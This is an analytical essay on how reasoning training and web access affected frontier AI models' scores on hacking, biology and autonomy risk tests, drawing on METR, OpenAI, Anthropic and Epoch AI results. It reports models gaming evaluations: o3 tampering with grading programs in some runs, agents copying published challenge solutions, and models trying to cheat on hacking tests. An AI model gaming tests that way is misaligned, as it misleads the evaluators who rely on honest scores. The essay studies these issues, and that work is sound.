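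A LessWrong forum thread, *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, compared o3's result with 54 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was less than two months older. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also reason at length before it answers, so this gap doesn't measure the difference between reasoning models and chat models. GPT-4o is a better example of a chat model, and METR later put its horizon at 9 minutes on the original tasks. But GPT-4o and o3 are almost a year apart, and reasoning training was not the only change between them.

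METR counted a run as a failure if the model cheated to get its score, for instance by tampering with the program that graded the work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on the main task set. Counting all of these runs as successes would have raised the average success rate by less than one percentage point. The effect on the time horizon could be larger if the cheating was concentrated in long tasks, where honest successes are rare. METR's rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can do the work, though it may slightly understate the ability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have done honestly.

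METR had little time to test o3, as with o1-preview. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying that it had used only simple agent programs and that more effort would probably yield higher scores. The scores for o1-preview may also have been too low for this reason, but o3 still clearly outperformed earlier models.

The lead did not extend to every kind of task. In another forum discussion, *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, readers noted that o3 did worse than other models on METR's five AI research tasks. One suggested that o3's training had resembled METR's main task set more than these research problems. Another replied that five tasks were too few to conclude much from. That is a serious limitation, but the first reader's suggestion fits o3-mini's results, which improved on coding but not on research-like work. Reinforcement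 learning is also easier to use on tasks that a program can mark, and most of METR's tasks can be marked that way.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) raised the estimate of o3's time horizon from an earlier 94 minutes to 121, with a 95% interval from 74 to 201. METR had expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, and switched to a different agent program. Most of the increase seems to come from the new tasks, with some random variation between runs. On the original tasks, the new program lowered o3's estimate from 94 minutes to 78. On the new tasks, the two programs gave almost the same result, 116 minutes with the old one and 119 with the new one.

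o3's estimated time horizon rose by nearly a third, but the old and new intervals overlap heavily, so the revision matters less than its size suggests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate rose only from 56 minutes to 60, so o3's revised horizon is about twice as long.

### When reasoning models pulled ahead

The date depends partly on which chat model is used for comparison. In September 2024 the best available chat model was the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the institutes later tested it and o1-preview, o1-preview scored 19 points higher on machine-learning engineering and 14 points higher on UK AISI's short tasks. METR was therefore probably right that its test had understated o1-preview. But the two models were level on single attempts at Cybench, and Anthropic's October update to Sonnet, released within six weeks of o1-preview, caught up with it on most of the institutes' tests.

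A chat model erased this advantage quickly, so it is weak evidence of a step change in autonomy. Stronger evidence came in 2025, first from o3-mini's coding score with tools and then, more convincingly, from o3's results across METR's wider set of tasks.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 and o4-mini to run code and search the web while reasoning, which addresses the weakness in tool use that METR and the institutes had found in o1-preview and o1. This training probably explains part of the gain. How much is unknown, because OpenAI also put more computation into reinforcement learning and has published no comparison of o3 with and without the tool training.

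## February 2025: deep research and web browsing in risk tests

Two months before it released o3, OpenAI published risk tests for deep research, a product built on an early version of that model. Deep research takes a question, searches the web over many steps and writes a report with citations. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, rated it medium in all four risk categories. No earlier OpenAI model had reached medium for hacking.

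OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. Some tasks had a known answer, while others were open-ended and came with a marking scheme. A reasoning model graded the results. The model learned from these tasks to search, click, scroll, read files and combine material from many websites. It could also write and run Python code in an isolated environment without internet access.

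Web access makes a model harder to test. If the answers are online, a model that browses can copy them and score well without having the skill being tested. Keeping the questions out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because the model finds the answers during the test. OpenAI therefore ran many of its tests both with and without browsing, which helps show how much of the rise in scores came from web access.

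### The first medium rating for hacking

OpenAI gave deep research more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges. The table shows the released version's scores.

| Level | No browsing, twelve attempts | Browsing, twelve attempts | Browsing, one attempt | Browsing, one attempt, contaminated runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
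| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

OpenAI found that deep research met its indicator for medium without browsing, so web access did not cause the new rating. Deep research fell short of the indicator for high even with browsing and with the contaminated runs included. Without browsing, it solved 47% of the professional challenges, compared with 16% for o1-preview in December. OpenAI had since repaired faults in fewer than 10% of the challenges, so the older scores may be slightly too low, but so few repairs are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

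OpenAI didn't think the release posed a significant risk to the public. In a CTF, the solver knows there is a weakness, gets a hint about it and has no defenders to evade. A real attacker has to find the important weaknesses among many unimportant ones and combine several of them over a long operation. OpenAI planned to build a cyber range, a simulated network for testing whole attacks. As with o1-preview, it based the rating on what the model could solve alone and did not report testing whether the model made human hackers faster.

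The other ratings were less of a change, since GPT-4o had already reached medium for persuasion and o3-mini for autonomy. Deep research solved 68% of SWE-bench Verified both with and without browsing. It also beat o1 by 30 points on the test of reproducing code changes by OpenAI's employees, where o3-mini had scored 0%. OpenAI turned browsing off for that test to protect its code. The result fits the view that o3-mini's zero came more from faulty tool calls than from weak reasoning, though deep research and o3-mini differ in other ways.

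### How much of the hacking gain came from looking up answers

With twelve attempts, browsing raised the score on professional challenges from 47% to 70%. OpenAI examined the runs and saw that in many of them the model had found crucial steps or complete flags in published solutions to the same challenge. It removed the runs in which the model had found hints or solutions. Some challenges then had fewer than twelve usable runs, so OpenAI recalculated the scores for single attempts.

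The professional score fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, which was within the margin of error of the score without browsing. The same was true at the other levels. OpenAI concluded that the gain from browsing came mainly from contamination.

The size of the drop gives a rough idea of how common contamination was. Suppose the scores are simple averages over runs, a share c of the professional runs were contaminated, and all of those succeeded. Then 29.6 = 100c + 17.7(1 − c), which makes c about 14%. The same calculation gives 29% for the collegiate challenges. These are minimums, because the share would be higher if some contaminated runs failed.

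Removing the runs that used leaked answers can make the corrected score too low or too high. It is too low if the model would have solved some of those challenges anyway. It is too high if the model mostly found leaked answers to the harder challenges, because the remaining runs are then disproportionately easy ones. Anthropic tested the first possibility with Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. The company flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways, blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still got 8 of them right.

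OpenAI's conclusion doesn't depend on the filtering alone, though. Runs without browsing gave about the same score, which makes the conclusion fairly convincing for single attempts. OpenAI published no corrected score for twelve attempts, which also give the model twelve chances to find a solution online, so it isn't clear how much of the rise from 47% to 70% would remain after correction.

Later work supports the conclusion. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss, a model with publicly available weights, to solve hacking challenges with a browser. OpenAI first used o3 to list websites with solutions, then blocked those sites and any page containing the flag. OpenAI reports that the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and that browsing turned up helpful information in only 4%.

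How often a model looks up answers also depends on its training and tools. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the renamed US AISI, checked Cybench runs for solutions copied from the internet. It found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. Such cases made up at least 0.3% of the runs, according to NIST, far below the share in OpenAI's browsing runs. Deep research probably looked up answers more often because OpenAI had trained it to search. But the UK AISI found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, often by searching for solutions.

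### Biology tests with and without browsing

Without browsing, the pre-mitigation model scored above 20%, OpenAI's approximate figure for human experts, on the long questions about each of the five stages of making a biological weapon. The earlier o1-preview had done poorly on the first stage, ideation. OpenAI wrote that this test was approaching saturation, meaning it would soon stop distinguishing between models. The released version refused the questions about the practical stages and scored 0% on them.

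SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied 350 unpublished questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments. With browsing, the pre-mitigation model scored 62%, which was 21 points above GPT-4o, and the released version scored 55%. The average human score was 40%, according to OpenAI's April card for o3 (OpenAI, 2025), which was below GPT-4o's score. OpenAI attributed part of deep research's improvement to useful information it found online, which couldn't have included the answers because nobody had published them.

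The other four tests showed small gains from browsing.

| Test | Score with browsing | Gain from browsing | Expert score | Published before the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLP-bench | Above 38.4% | 2 points | 38.4% | Yes |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 28% | 1 point | 42% (median) | Yes, as multiple choice |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 72% | 4 points | 80% (consensus) | No |
| WMDP biology | 90% | 3 points | – | Yes |

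In its text on the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI gives scores of 68% with browsing and 72% without, but also reports that browsing raised the score by 4 points. It probably swapped the two scores.

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. OpenAI used 1,520 of its biology questions, so a 3-point gain means about 46 more correct answers, which is more than chance would usually produce. ProtocolQA has only 108 questions, so a 1-point gain means about one more correct answer and could easily be due to chance.

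The small gain on tacit knowledge is more surprising, because browsing should help with questions that depend on obscure facts, where reasoning training had done little. Browsing does help a great deal when the facts are easy to find. On SimpleQA, the test of factual recall, OpenAI reported 49% accuracy for o3 without browsing, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 95% with it. On the tacit knowledge questions, however, browsing raised o3's score by only 7 points and did not raise o4-mini's. The results suggest that much of the hands-on knowledge these questions ask for is either not online or hard for an agent to recognise.

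### What "on the cusp" meant

OpenAI kept the biology rating at medium for the same reason as with o1-preview, but added that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Models with that ability would be rated high risk, and OpenAI expected its models to reach that level soon. Its summary left out the argument about laboratory skills it had made in September and encouraged others to prepare for information to become a much smaller barrier, for instance by guarding dangerous materials better.

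OpenAI did not say which tests it meant. Deep research scored above 63% on the tacit knowledge test, enough to beat four in five experts, and it beat the average person on the virology test. But GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated low, had also done both. On the more realistic short-answer version of ProtocolQA, deep research scored far below the median expert.

Specialists from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences, also used the model to explore 31 scenarios for designing a new biological threat. They found it clearly better than o1 at connecting ideas from separate sources, but none of its answers was both novel and technically feasible. They were testing whether the model could help design novel threats, while "on the cusp" referred to helping novices create known ones.

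A different group of experts judged that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" by deep research. This is compatible with OpenAI's warning, and even with the model having already crossed the threshold, because a person can get meaningful help without being fully enabled. The 2023 framework's definition of high risk, which also refers to enabling people, sounds more demanding than meaningful help, so the warning depends partly on which standard OpenAI had in mind.

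The warning is better read as a forecast than as a test result, because OpenAI reported no trial in which novices used deep research. OpenAI repeated the warning in April for o3 and o4-mini, and in July it treated the next research agent as high risk as a precaution.

### When looking things up is the capability

People who have already solved a CTF challenge publish their solutions, but a hacker attacking a new target has no solution to copy. Removing the runs in which the agent found a published solution therefore makes the test more like the real task. In biology, however, someone who wants to cause harm can find the same papers and protocols that an agent finds during a test. Removing every run in which the agent found something useful would exclude much of the ability that the test should measure.

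*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cases by what the agent finds. It may find only pages about the test, or it may find the exact wording of a question or the article the question is based on, without the answer. In the worst cases, it finds the question and answer together. Copying an answer key provides no evidence about risk. Finding the article is harder to classify because it spoils a test of reasoning but is real help to a person with the same problem.

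Comparing scores with and without browsing only partly solves this. OpenAI reasonably argued that the small differences on BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA suggested little copying. But a large difference on a published test could come from either copying or good research. The virology and tacit knowledge tests are better evidence on this point because their questions are unpublished, so a model can search the scientific literature but can't look up the answers.

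An agent may help a novice even when the information is public, because the novice may not know what to search for or which of two conflicting protocols to trust. Boaz Barak of OpenAI acknowledged, in a post quoted in *gpt agent is standing by*, that some people think models only provide information that a search could find. This is a more basic objection to counting search as a dangerous capability, and it rightly compares the agent with what a novice could find unaided. If the novice could find the same paper, the agent adds only speed. Measuring how much an agent helps novices choose searches and judge protocols requires studies of people, such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which looked at novices using models for biology work on computers.

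### Later tests of research agents

In April 2025, a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 43% on the short-answer ProtocolQA questions. It was the only model in OpenAI's comparison to beat the median expert's 42%. The lead was only about one question, but it could easily have been mistaken for a milestone. By July, OpenAI had removed more contamination and lowered o3's score, and every model was again below the median expert.

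The July tests were for ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with tools to operate a browser visually and use a command line. SecureBio's testers found it about as good as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required finding and comparing several sources. On ten very hard questions that depended mainly on searching the literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. The testers had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours ChatGPT agent, and ten questions is a very small sample. But ChatGPT agent did no better than o3 on 15 hard virology questions chosen in a similar way, so the selection alone probably doesn't explain its lead on the literature questions.

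On two other question sets in SecureBio's tests, the agent unexpectedly stopped running long searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. Searching may therefore account for most of its advantage, though the agent also spent less time reasoning.

Two SecureBio virologists found that the agent gave more accurate citations than earlier models and made information in obscure publications easier to access. A novice searching alone might not get this help. In a separate exercise, seven experts rated the agent's factual advice as close to a specialist's but found it less reliable at carrying out tasks. It still made errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

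In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI describes training versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and in hacking, both with a browser. Browsing and removing the model's tendency to refuse accounted for most of the improvement in biology but helped little in hacking. On SecureBio's tests, the biology version scored about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with browsing. The paper is OpenAI's own account, but its results support treating web access as a larger part of the risk in biology than in hacking.

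Wang and colleagues give an outside estimate of how much of such a gain is real. They tested an Alibaba research agent on medical exams and on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The agent scored 15.4% on those 149 questions without search and 24.8% with it. It scored 20.8% on the questions where its searches turned up no pages linked to the test. The researchers treat the 4-point difference between 24.8% and 20.8% as inflation, which would mean that more than half of the gain from searching is real.

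Even 4 points may overstate the inflation. The percentages correspond to 23 right answers without search and 37 with it, and the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions. At most three of the 14 extra right answers could have come from copying, unless the detection method missed some. The rest of the 4 points may reflect easier questions. On MedQA, one of the medical exams, the agent scored lower on the questions where its searches led to pages linked to the test, so the two groups of questions differ in other ways. The agent found answers more often on older tests, including for nearly a quarter of the questions on MedMCQA.

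Research agents can also use scientific software, where copying answers is less of a concern. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can design potentially dangerous mutations. Letting the models use tools over several rounds raised their combined risk score from 0.359 to 0.475. The weaker models tended to gain more, which may mean the tools limit what any model can achieve. The models also had more rounds of work when they used tools, so the tools may not account for the whole gain.

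## Separating reasoning training from model scale

Between GPT-4o and deep research, OpenAI added web access, reasoning training, other new tools and much longer computation for each answer, and it may also have used a different base model and newer data. Any of these could raise a score on a hacking test.

A clean experiment would test a smaller and a larger base model, each with and without reasoning training, using the same tools and compute limit for all four versions. Published risk tests cover only parts of this design. The most useful evidence comes from tests of a very large chat model, a model that lets users switch off long reasoning, a pair of Chinese models with a common base, and an open model that OpenAI trained to be dangerous.

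### GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called its largest model yet. The extra computation went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium risk for CBRN and persuasion and low risk for hacking and autonomy. It also reported that the model did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most risk tests.

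The table compares the released versions of GPT-4.5 and deep research. Deep research could browse the web in the biology tests but not in the hacking test.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 55% | −1 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| WMDP biology | 85% | 90% | 5 |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 18% | 28% | 10 |
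| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 68% | 30 |
| Resource acquisition tasks | 40% | 78% | 38 |
| Professional hacking challenges, twelve attempts | 2% | 47% | 45 |

Scale alone was enough to match a reasoning model on multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on specialist knowledge, but it fell far short on tasks with many steps. The same split appeared in the hacking test. GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the high-school challenges, about the same as o1-preview's 50% in December, but only 16% of the collegiate challenges and 2% of the professional ones, where o1-preview solved 25% and 16%.

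Troubleshooting falls in between. The ten-point gap on ProtocolQA is about 11 questions out of 108, not much more than chance could produce, and o1 led GPT-4.5 by only six points. But GPT-4.5 also trailed o1, o3-mini and deep research on BioLP-bench, which has 800 questions. On the long questions about making a biological weapon, a pre-mitigation version of GPT-4.5 beat OpenAI's rough figure of 20% for experts on three of the five stages. It narrowly missed that figure on the release stage and scored zero on the formulation stage. Deep research had passed 20% on all five stages without browsing.

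Some of the large gaps may be partly due to tools. GPT-4.5 scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified, while o3-mini scored 39% with OpenAI's simpler agent program and 61% with better tools. Scores on the resource acquisition tasks are also erratic. The pre-mitigation GPT-4.5 scored 25% and the released version 40%, though the two differ mainly in safety training. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, GPT-4.5, o1, o3-mini and deep research all won medals in 11% of competitions with one attempt at each.

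METR had access to an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for seven days. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 30 minutes and placed its overall performance between GPT-4o and o1. The estimate may be a little low because METR ran GPT-4.5 in an agent program tuned for o1.

The larger chat model did better at persuasion. OpenAI had models try to talk GPT-4o into donating money and, in a separate game, into saying a secret codeword without noticing. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model, and won 72% of the codeword games. Deep research won 24%, fewer than GPT-4o did when it played the manipulator. These results give no evidence that reasoning training helped, though games between two models are poor evidence about persuading people.

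GPT-4.5's biology rating matters most for interpreting o1-preview's rating in September 2024. OpenAI rated both models medium because they could help experts. Since a chat model could also reach medium, the move from low to medium is not by itself evidence that reasoning training was necessary. In hacking and autonomy, the ratings did follow reasoning training, with deep research rated medium in both and GPT-4.5 rated low.

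GPT-4.5 is still an imperfect control. OpenAI has not published its size or training compute. OpenAI also trained it partly on data derived from smaller models, but has not said whether any of those were reasoning models. If some were, GPT-4.5 indirectly received a little reasoning training, and the true gap is wider than the table shows.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on or off

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the same month, lets users turn long reasoning on or off and set how many tokens it may take. Both modes use the same trained network, so the effects of reasoning training remain when long reasoning is off, and comparing the two modes isolates test-time compute. Seeing the effects of the training requires comparing the mode without long reasoning to an older chat model, such as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

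Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports results with thinking on and off for only a few risk tests. Anthropic varied the length of thinking on four parts of LAB-Bench, and more thinking raised the score only on ProtocolQA. It did not help with reading figures, handling DNA and protein sequences, or Cloning Scenarios. o1-preview had also gained on ProtocolQA and not on Cloning Scenarios, so reasoning helped in the same place for two developers' models, at least within this one collection of tests. On 33 expert-written questions about biological weapons, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts on 17, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27, and the graders said that thinking often didn't seem to produce a better answer.

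For most other tests Anthropic compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking available, to the October Sonnet. The gains were small.

| Test | October Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Easy hacking challenges | 11 of 23 | 13 of 23 |
| Medium hacking challenges | 2 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Cybench, at least one success | 14 of 34 | 15 of 34 |

Differences of one or two challenges could easily be luck. The two models scored about the same on SecureBio's virology questions, and both beat the human baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 23% of the harder SWE-bench Verified problems, below Anthropic's 50% threshold for autonomy. Anthropic found that on such tasks it had crossed no threshold that the October Sonnet hadn't already reached.

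The most striking hacking result depended on Incalmo, an attack program that handles the low-level steps while the model makes the larger decisions. Anthropic's partners built it, along with three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. With Incalmo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole all the target data in two of the three networks at least once in five tries. Without such help, it solved none of four smaller network challenges in up to 30 attempts. The tasks were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the model was weaker at carrying out individual steps than at planning the attack. Anthropic cautioned that Incalmo did not yet work outside these scenarios.

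Anthropic also ran two uplift trials. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57%. The uplift was about 2.1 times in both groups. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times kept the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. One employee with the model scored 91%, but every plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

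No model could have reached the upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, in this trial. The internet-only groups scored 24% and 27%, so even a perfect average score would have been an uplift of only about four times. The lower threshold was reachable, at an average of about 67% for the outside group and 76% for the employees. The comparison with the older model is more informative about reasoning training than either threshold. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well in this trial as the October Sonnet, a chat model. The ability to reason at length added no visible uplift, but scores varied so widely between participants that the trial could have missed a modest one.

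Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still well short of its ASL-3 thresholds and released it under ASL-2. It had tested six versions during training and given decision-makers the highest score from any of them. It also warned of "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. That warning proved right in May, when Anthropic found Claude Opus 4 clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of its stand-in tests for CBRN work. Both models can reason at length, so the difference can't be explained by one having reasoning training and the other lacking it. A larger model, better data or more reinforcement learning might explain it.

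### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as its chat model V3 and published the weights of both, so outsiders could test the pair. METR ran them on its autonomy tasks, which do not cover biology.

DeepSeek-R1, which had reasoning training, had only a slightly longer time horizon than DeepSeek-V3. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) puts R1's at slightly over 35 minutes and V3's at slightly under 33. METR allowed R1 up to 8 million tokens per run but limited V3 to 2 million (*DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, 2025), so even this small gap may not be due to reasoning training alone. On six hard AI research problems, V3 did about as well as a human expert at the 24th percentile when both had eight hours, and R1 reached the 28th percentile with 16 hours.

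METR called the result surprising because R1 was far ahead of V3 on other tests. DeepSeek had reported gains of 30 and 38 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, two sets of self-contained programming problems. But the gains were only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3 on Aider-Polyglot, another coding test. R1's advantage was smaller on work that required changing existing code, and it nearly disappeared when the model had to act as an agent.

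METR's staff read the runs and saw why. R1 sometimes called a tool and then invented the output without waiting for it. It returned no command, or several, when the instructions asked for exactly one, and it often failed to fix its own code after repeated tries. METR speculated that basic training in agent work could raise R1's scores considerably. Similar faults had held back o1-preview and o1, so R1 is another case in which reasoning training transferred poorly to autonomous tasks.

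However, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier version of R1, which it had built on an older base model, according to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. V3 already had some of the benefit of reasoning training, so comparing it with R1 understates the effect of that training. DeepSeek also used supervised fine-tuning on R1, so reinforcement learning was not the only difference between the two models. METR noted that the gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview on its tasks was much larger, though OpenAI may have changed more than the reasoning training between those two.

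### Training gpt-oss for biology and hacking

OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* tested what more reinforcement learning could add to its open model gpt-oss, which could already reason. OpenAI assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, who could not build such a model but could train it further. For biology, OpenAI collected published question sets, internal data and laboratory protocols into which o3 had inserted errors for the model to find. For hacking, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

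On OpenAI's own biology tests, the resulting model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored lower on the rest. It scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. It was still worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, although OpenAI had built the special data to improve that skill. In hacking, its score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither model completed any of five cyber ranges without hints. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in both areas.

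The hacking version failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, made faulty tool calls and abandoned promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on agent work, which probably explains why training on a few hundred more challenges changed so little.

This is good evidence that narrow training adds little capability to a model that has already had broad reasoning training. It doesn't show that reasoning training as a whole adds little, because OpenAI had no version of gpt-oss without reasoning training. It also doesn't show why gpt-oss performed below o3, since OpenAI has not disclosed o3's size or training.

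The study offers one possible explanation, that many harmful capabilities come more from combining knowledge of the world than from reasoning. If so, further pretraining might do what reinforcement learning did not. But another of the study's results is evidence against this. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half in gpt-oss's pretraining, but not in o4-mini's. After OpenAI removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. If the missing data had contained important knowledge, gpt-oss should have done worse.

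### Measuring the gain in pretraining compute

Scale and reasoning training both raise scores. Epoch AI compared their effects using the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement as reasoning training.

Epoch took OpenAI's GPT series and fitted an S-shaped curve relating each model's pretraining compute to its score on a test. It then found the point on the curve that matches the reasoning model's score, read off the compute there, and divided by the compute of the chat model it assumed to be the base:

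gain = (compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score) / (compute of the base model)

In an invented example, a chat model scores 50% and a reasoning model scores 73%, which is a rise from 0 to about 1 in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the fitted curve rises by 1 in log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute, the gain is equivalent to a tenfold increase. If the curve rises by only 0.5, the same 23-point gain is equivalent to a hundredfold increase. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the slope of the curve, which Epoch had to fit to a few models.

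Epoch's estimate was about 9 for o1 at its high reasoning setting, compared with GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Epoch thinks the reasoning models it examined probably took less than 20% more training compute than their base models. It also assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October Sonnet with reasoning training added, and got values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

Epoch also compared Claude's gain with thinking off to its gain with thinking on, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, a tenfold gain would mean a little over threefold from each. This is only a rough split, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with thinking off.

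o3 is the most doubtful case. Epoch calculated its gain with GPT-4o as the base but thought it very possible that OpenAI had built o3 on GPT-4.1, a later chat model. If so, the calculation credits reasoning training with whatever GPT-4.1 had already gained over GPT-4o. The estimates may err in the other direction too. Newer GPT models benefited from better pretraining methods as well as more compute, and a curve that ignores this makes compute look more powerful than it is, so a given jump in score translates into too small a gain.

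Memorised answers could also distort the figures, but METR found little sign of this on GPQA. It tested V3, GPT-4o and the October Sonnet on questions paraphrased by o1 and on 18 questions that the test's creators had never published. The models scored about the same on the paraphrased questions as on the originals, and around 10% better on the unpublished ones. METR did not run this check on o1 itself.

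Epoch's three tests all cover science or mathematics, and none measures risk. Even GPQA is a poor guide to biology, since most of o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o on it came from physics and chemistry. Epoch found essentially no benefit from reasoning on about 10% of a wider set of tests. It expects larger gains where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. A program can also check whether a model has found the hidden string in a hacking challenge, but it can't check advice on growing a virus in the same way.

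Comparing o1-preview with GPT-4.5 shows that no single factor will carry over to risk tests. o1-preview was level with GPT-4.5 on easy hacking challenges, clearly ahead on professional ones, and perhaps slightly behind on tacit knowledge. If reasoning training worked like a fixed increase in pretraining compute, o1-preview should be ahead on every test or behind on every test, apart from chance. In the codeword game, deep research did worse than GPT-4o, which would put the factor below 1. A factor like 9 may be about right for science exams but far too low for hacking and too high for specialist knowledge.

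### New abilities or greater reliability

The results so far compare how often models succeed, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or, as Yue and colleagues argued, only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

OpenAI's hacking results allow a rough comparison on a dangerous capability. Deep research, with one attempt per challenge and contaminated runs removed, did better at every difficulty level than GPT-4.5 with twelve attempts. On the professional challenges, it scored 18% to GPT-4.5's 2%. This counts against the simplest version of the reliability view, in which a few extra attempts would make up for the lack of reasoning training. But GPT-4.5 is not deep research's base model, and in Yue and colleagues' experiments, a base model often needed far more than twelve attempts to overtake its trained counterpart.

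The same limit applies to the cryptography challenge that only o1 solved when the US and UK institutes gave each model ten attempts. The other models might also be able to solve it occasionally, so o1's success may not reflect a new ability. A model that solves a challenge 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰), and one that solves it 1% of the time has a 90% chance. Distinguishing a rare ability from no ability takes hundreds of attempts, which risk tests seldom include.

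OpenAI did extrapolate that far for gpt-oss, with a formula that allows for repeated attempts failing for the same reason:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and an α below 1 means that each further attempt helps less than an independent one would. OpenAI estimated from its fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. It thought this number of attempts might be feasible for a well-funded group searching open-source code for weaknesses on its own machines, but would deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

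If Yue and colleagues are right, an attacker who can check results automatically and run hundreds of attempts can already get much of a reasoning model's hacking ability from its base model. Developers could estimate how dangerous a planned reasoning model might be by sampling its base model many times before reasoning training, and the upper limit on that danger would rise mainly with pretraining. The finding is less reassuring in biology, because a novice can't tell which of hundreds of protocols would work.

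If reinforcement learning does add abilities, tests of the base model can't set an upper limit on what the trained model can do, however many attempts they allow. Further training could then make a model more dangerous without any increase in base model size to alert developers, so they would have to repeat their risk tests after each substantial round of reinforcement learning. The gpt-oss study found little such growth in hacking ability, but it used only 264 challenges and a model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. It is therefore weak evidence about what a much larger training run would do.

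## Spring 2025: older tests stop telling models apart

By April 2025, when OpenAI published its risk results for o3, several of the tests it had relied on since September 2024 were close to saturation. A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates models or no longer rules out a level of risk, and the two often happen at different times.

When a model scores near the maximum on a test, the test can't show how much better its successor is. If one model solves 90% of the tasks, the next can gain ten points at most, whether it is slightly better or vastly better. Scores get closer to the maximum when a task counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Given twelve independent attempts, a model with a 20% chance of solving a task each time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once. A model with a 40% chance each time has a 99.8% chance, so doubling the success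 rate per attempt adds only seven points.

The other failure limits what a developer can claim. A company might argue that its model can't coach a novice through laboratory work because it is worse than a scientist at troubleshooting. It can no longer argue this once the model beats scientists on the test, even if they score only 40% and the model 45%. The model may still be harmless, but the test is no longer evidence of that.

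### Hacking scores from GPT-4o to o3

OpenAI's capture-the-flag results run from August 2024 to April 2025. All the scores below are for models without web browsing.

| Model and date | Attempts | High school | Collegiate | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 10 | 19% | 0% | 1% |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 12 | 43% | 0% | 7% |
| o1-preview, retested December 2024 | 12 | 50% | 25% | 16% |
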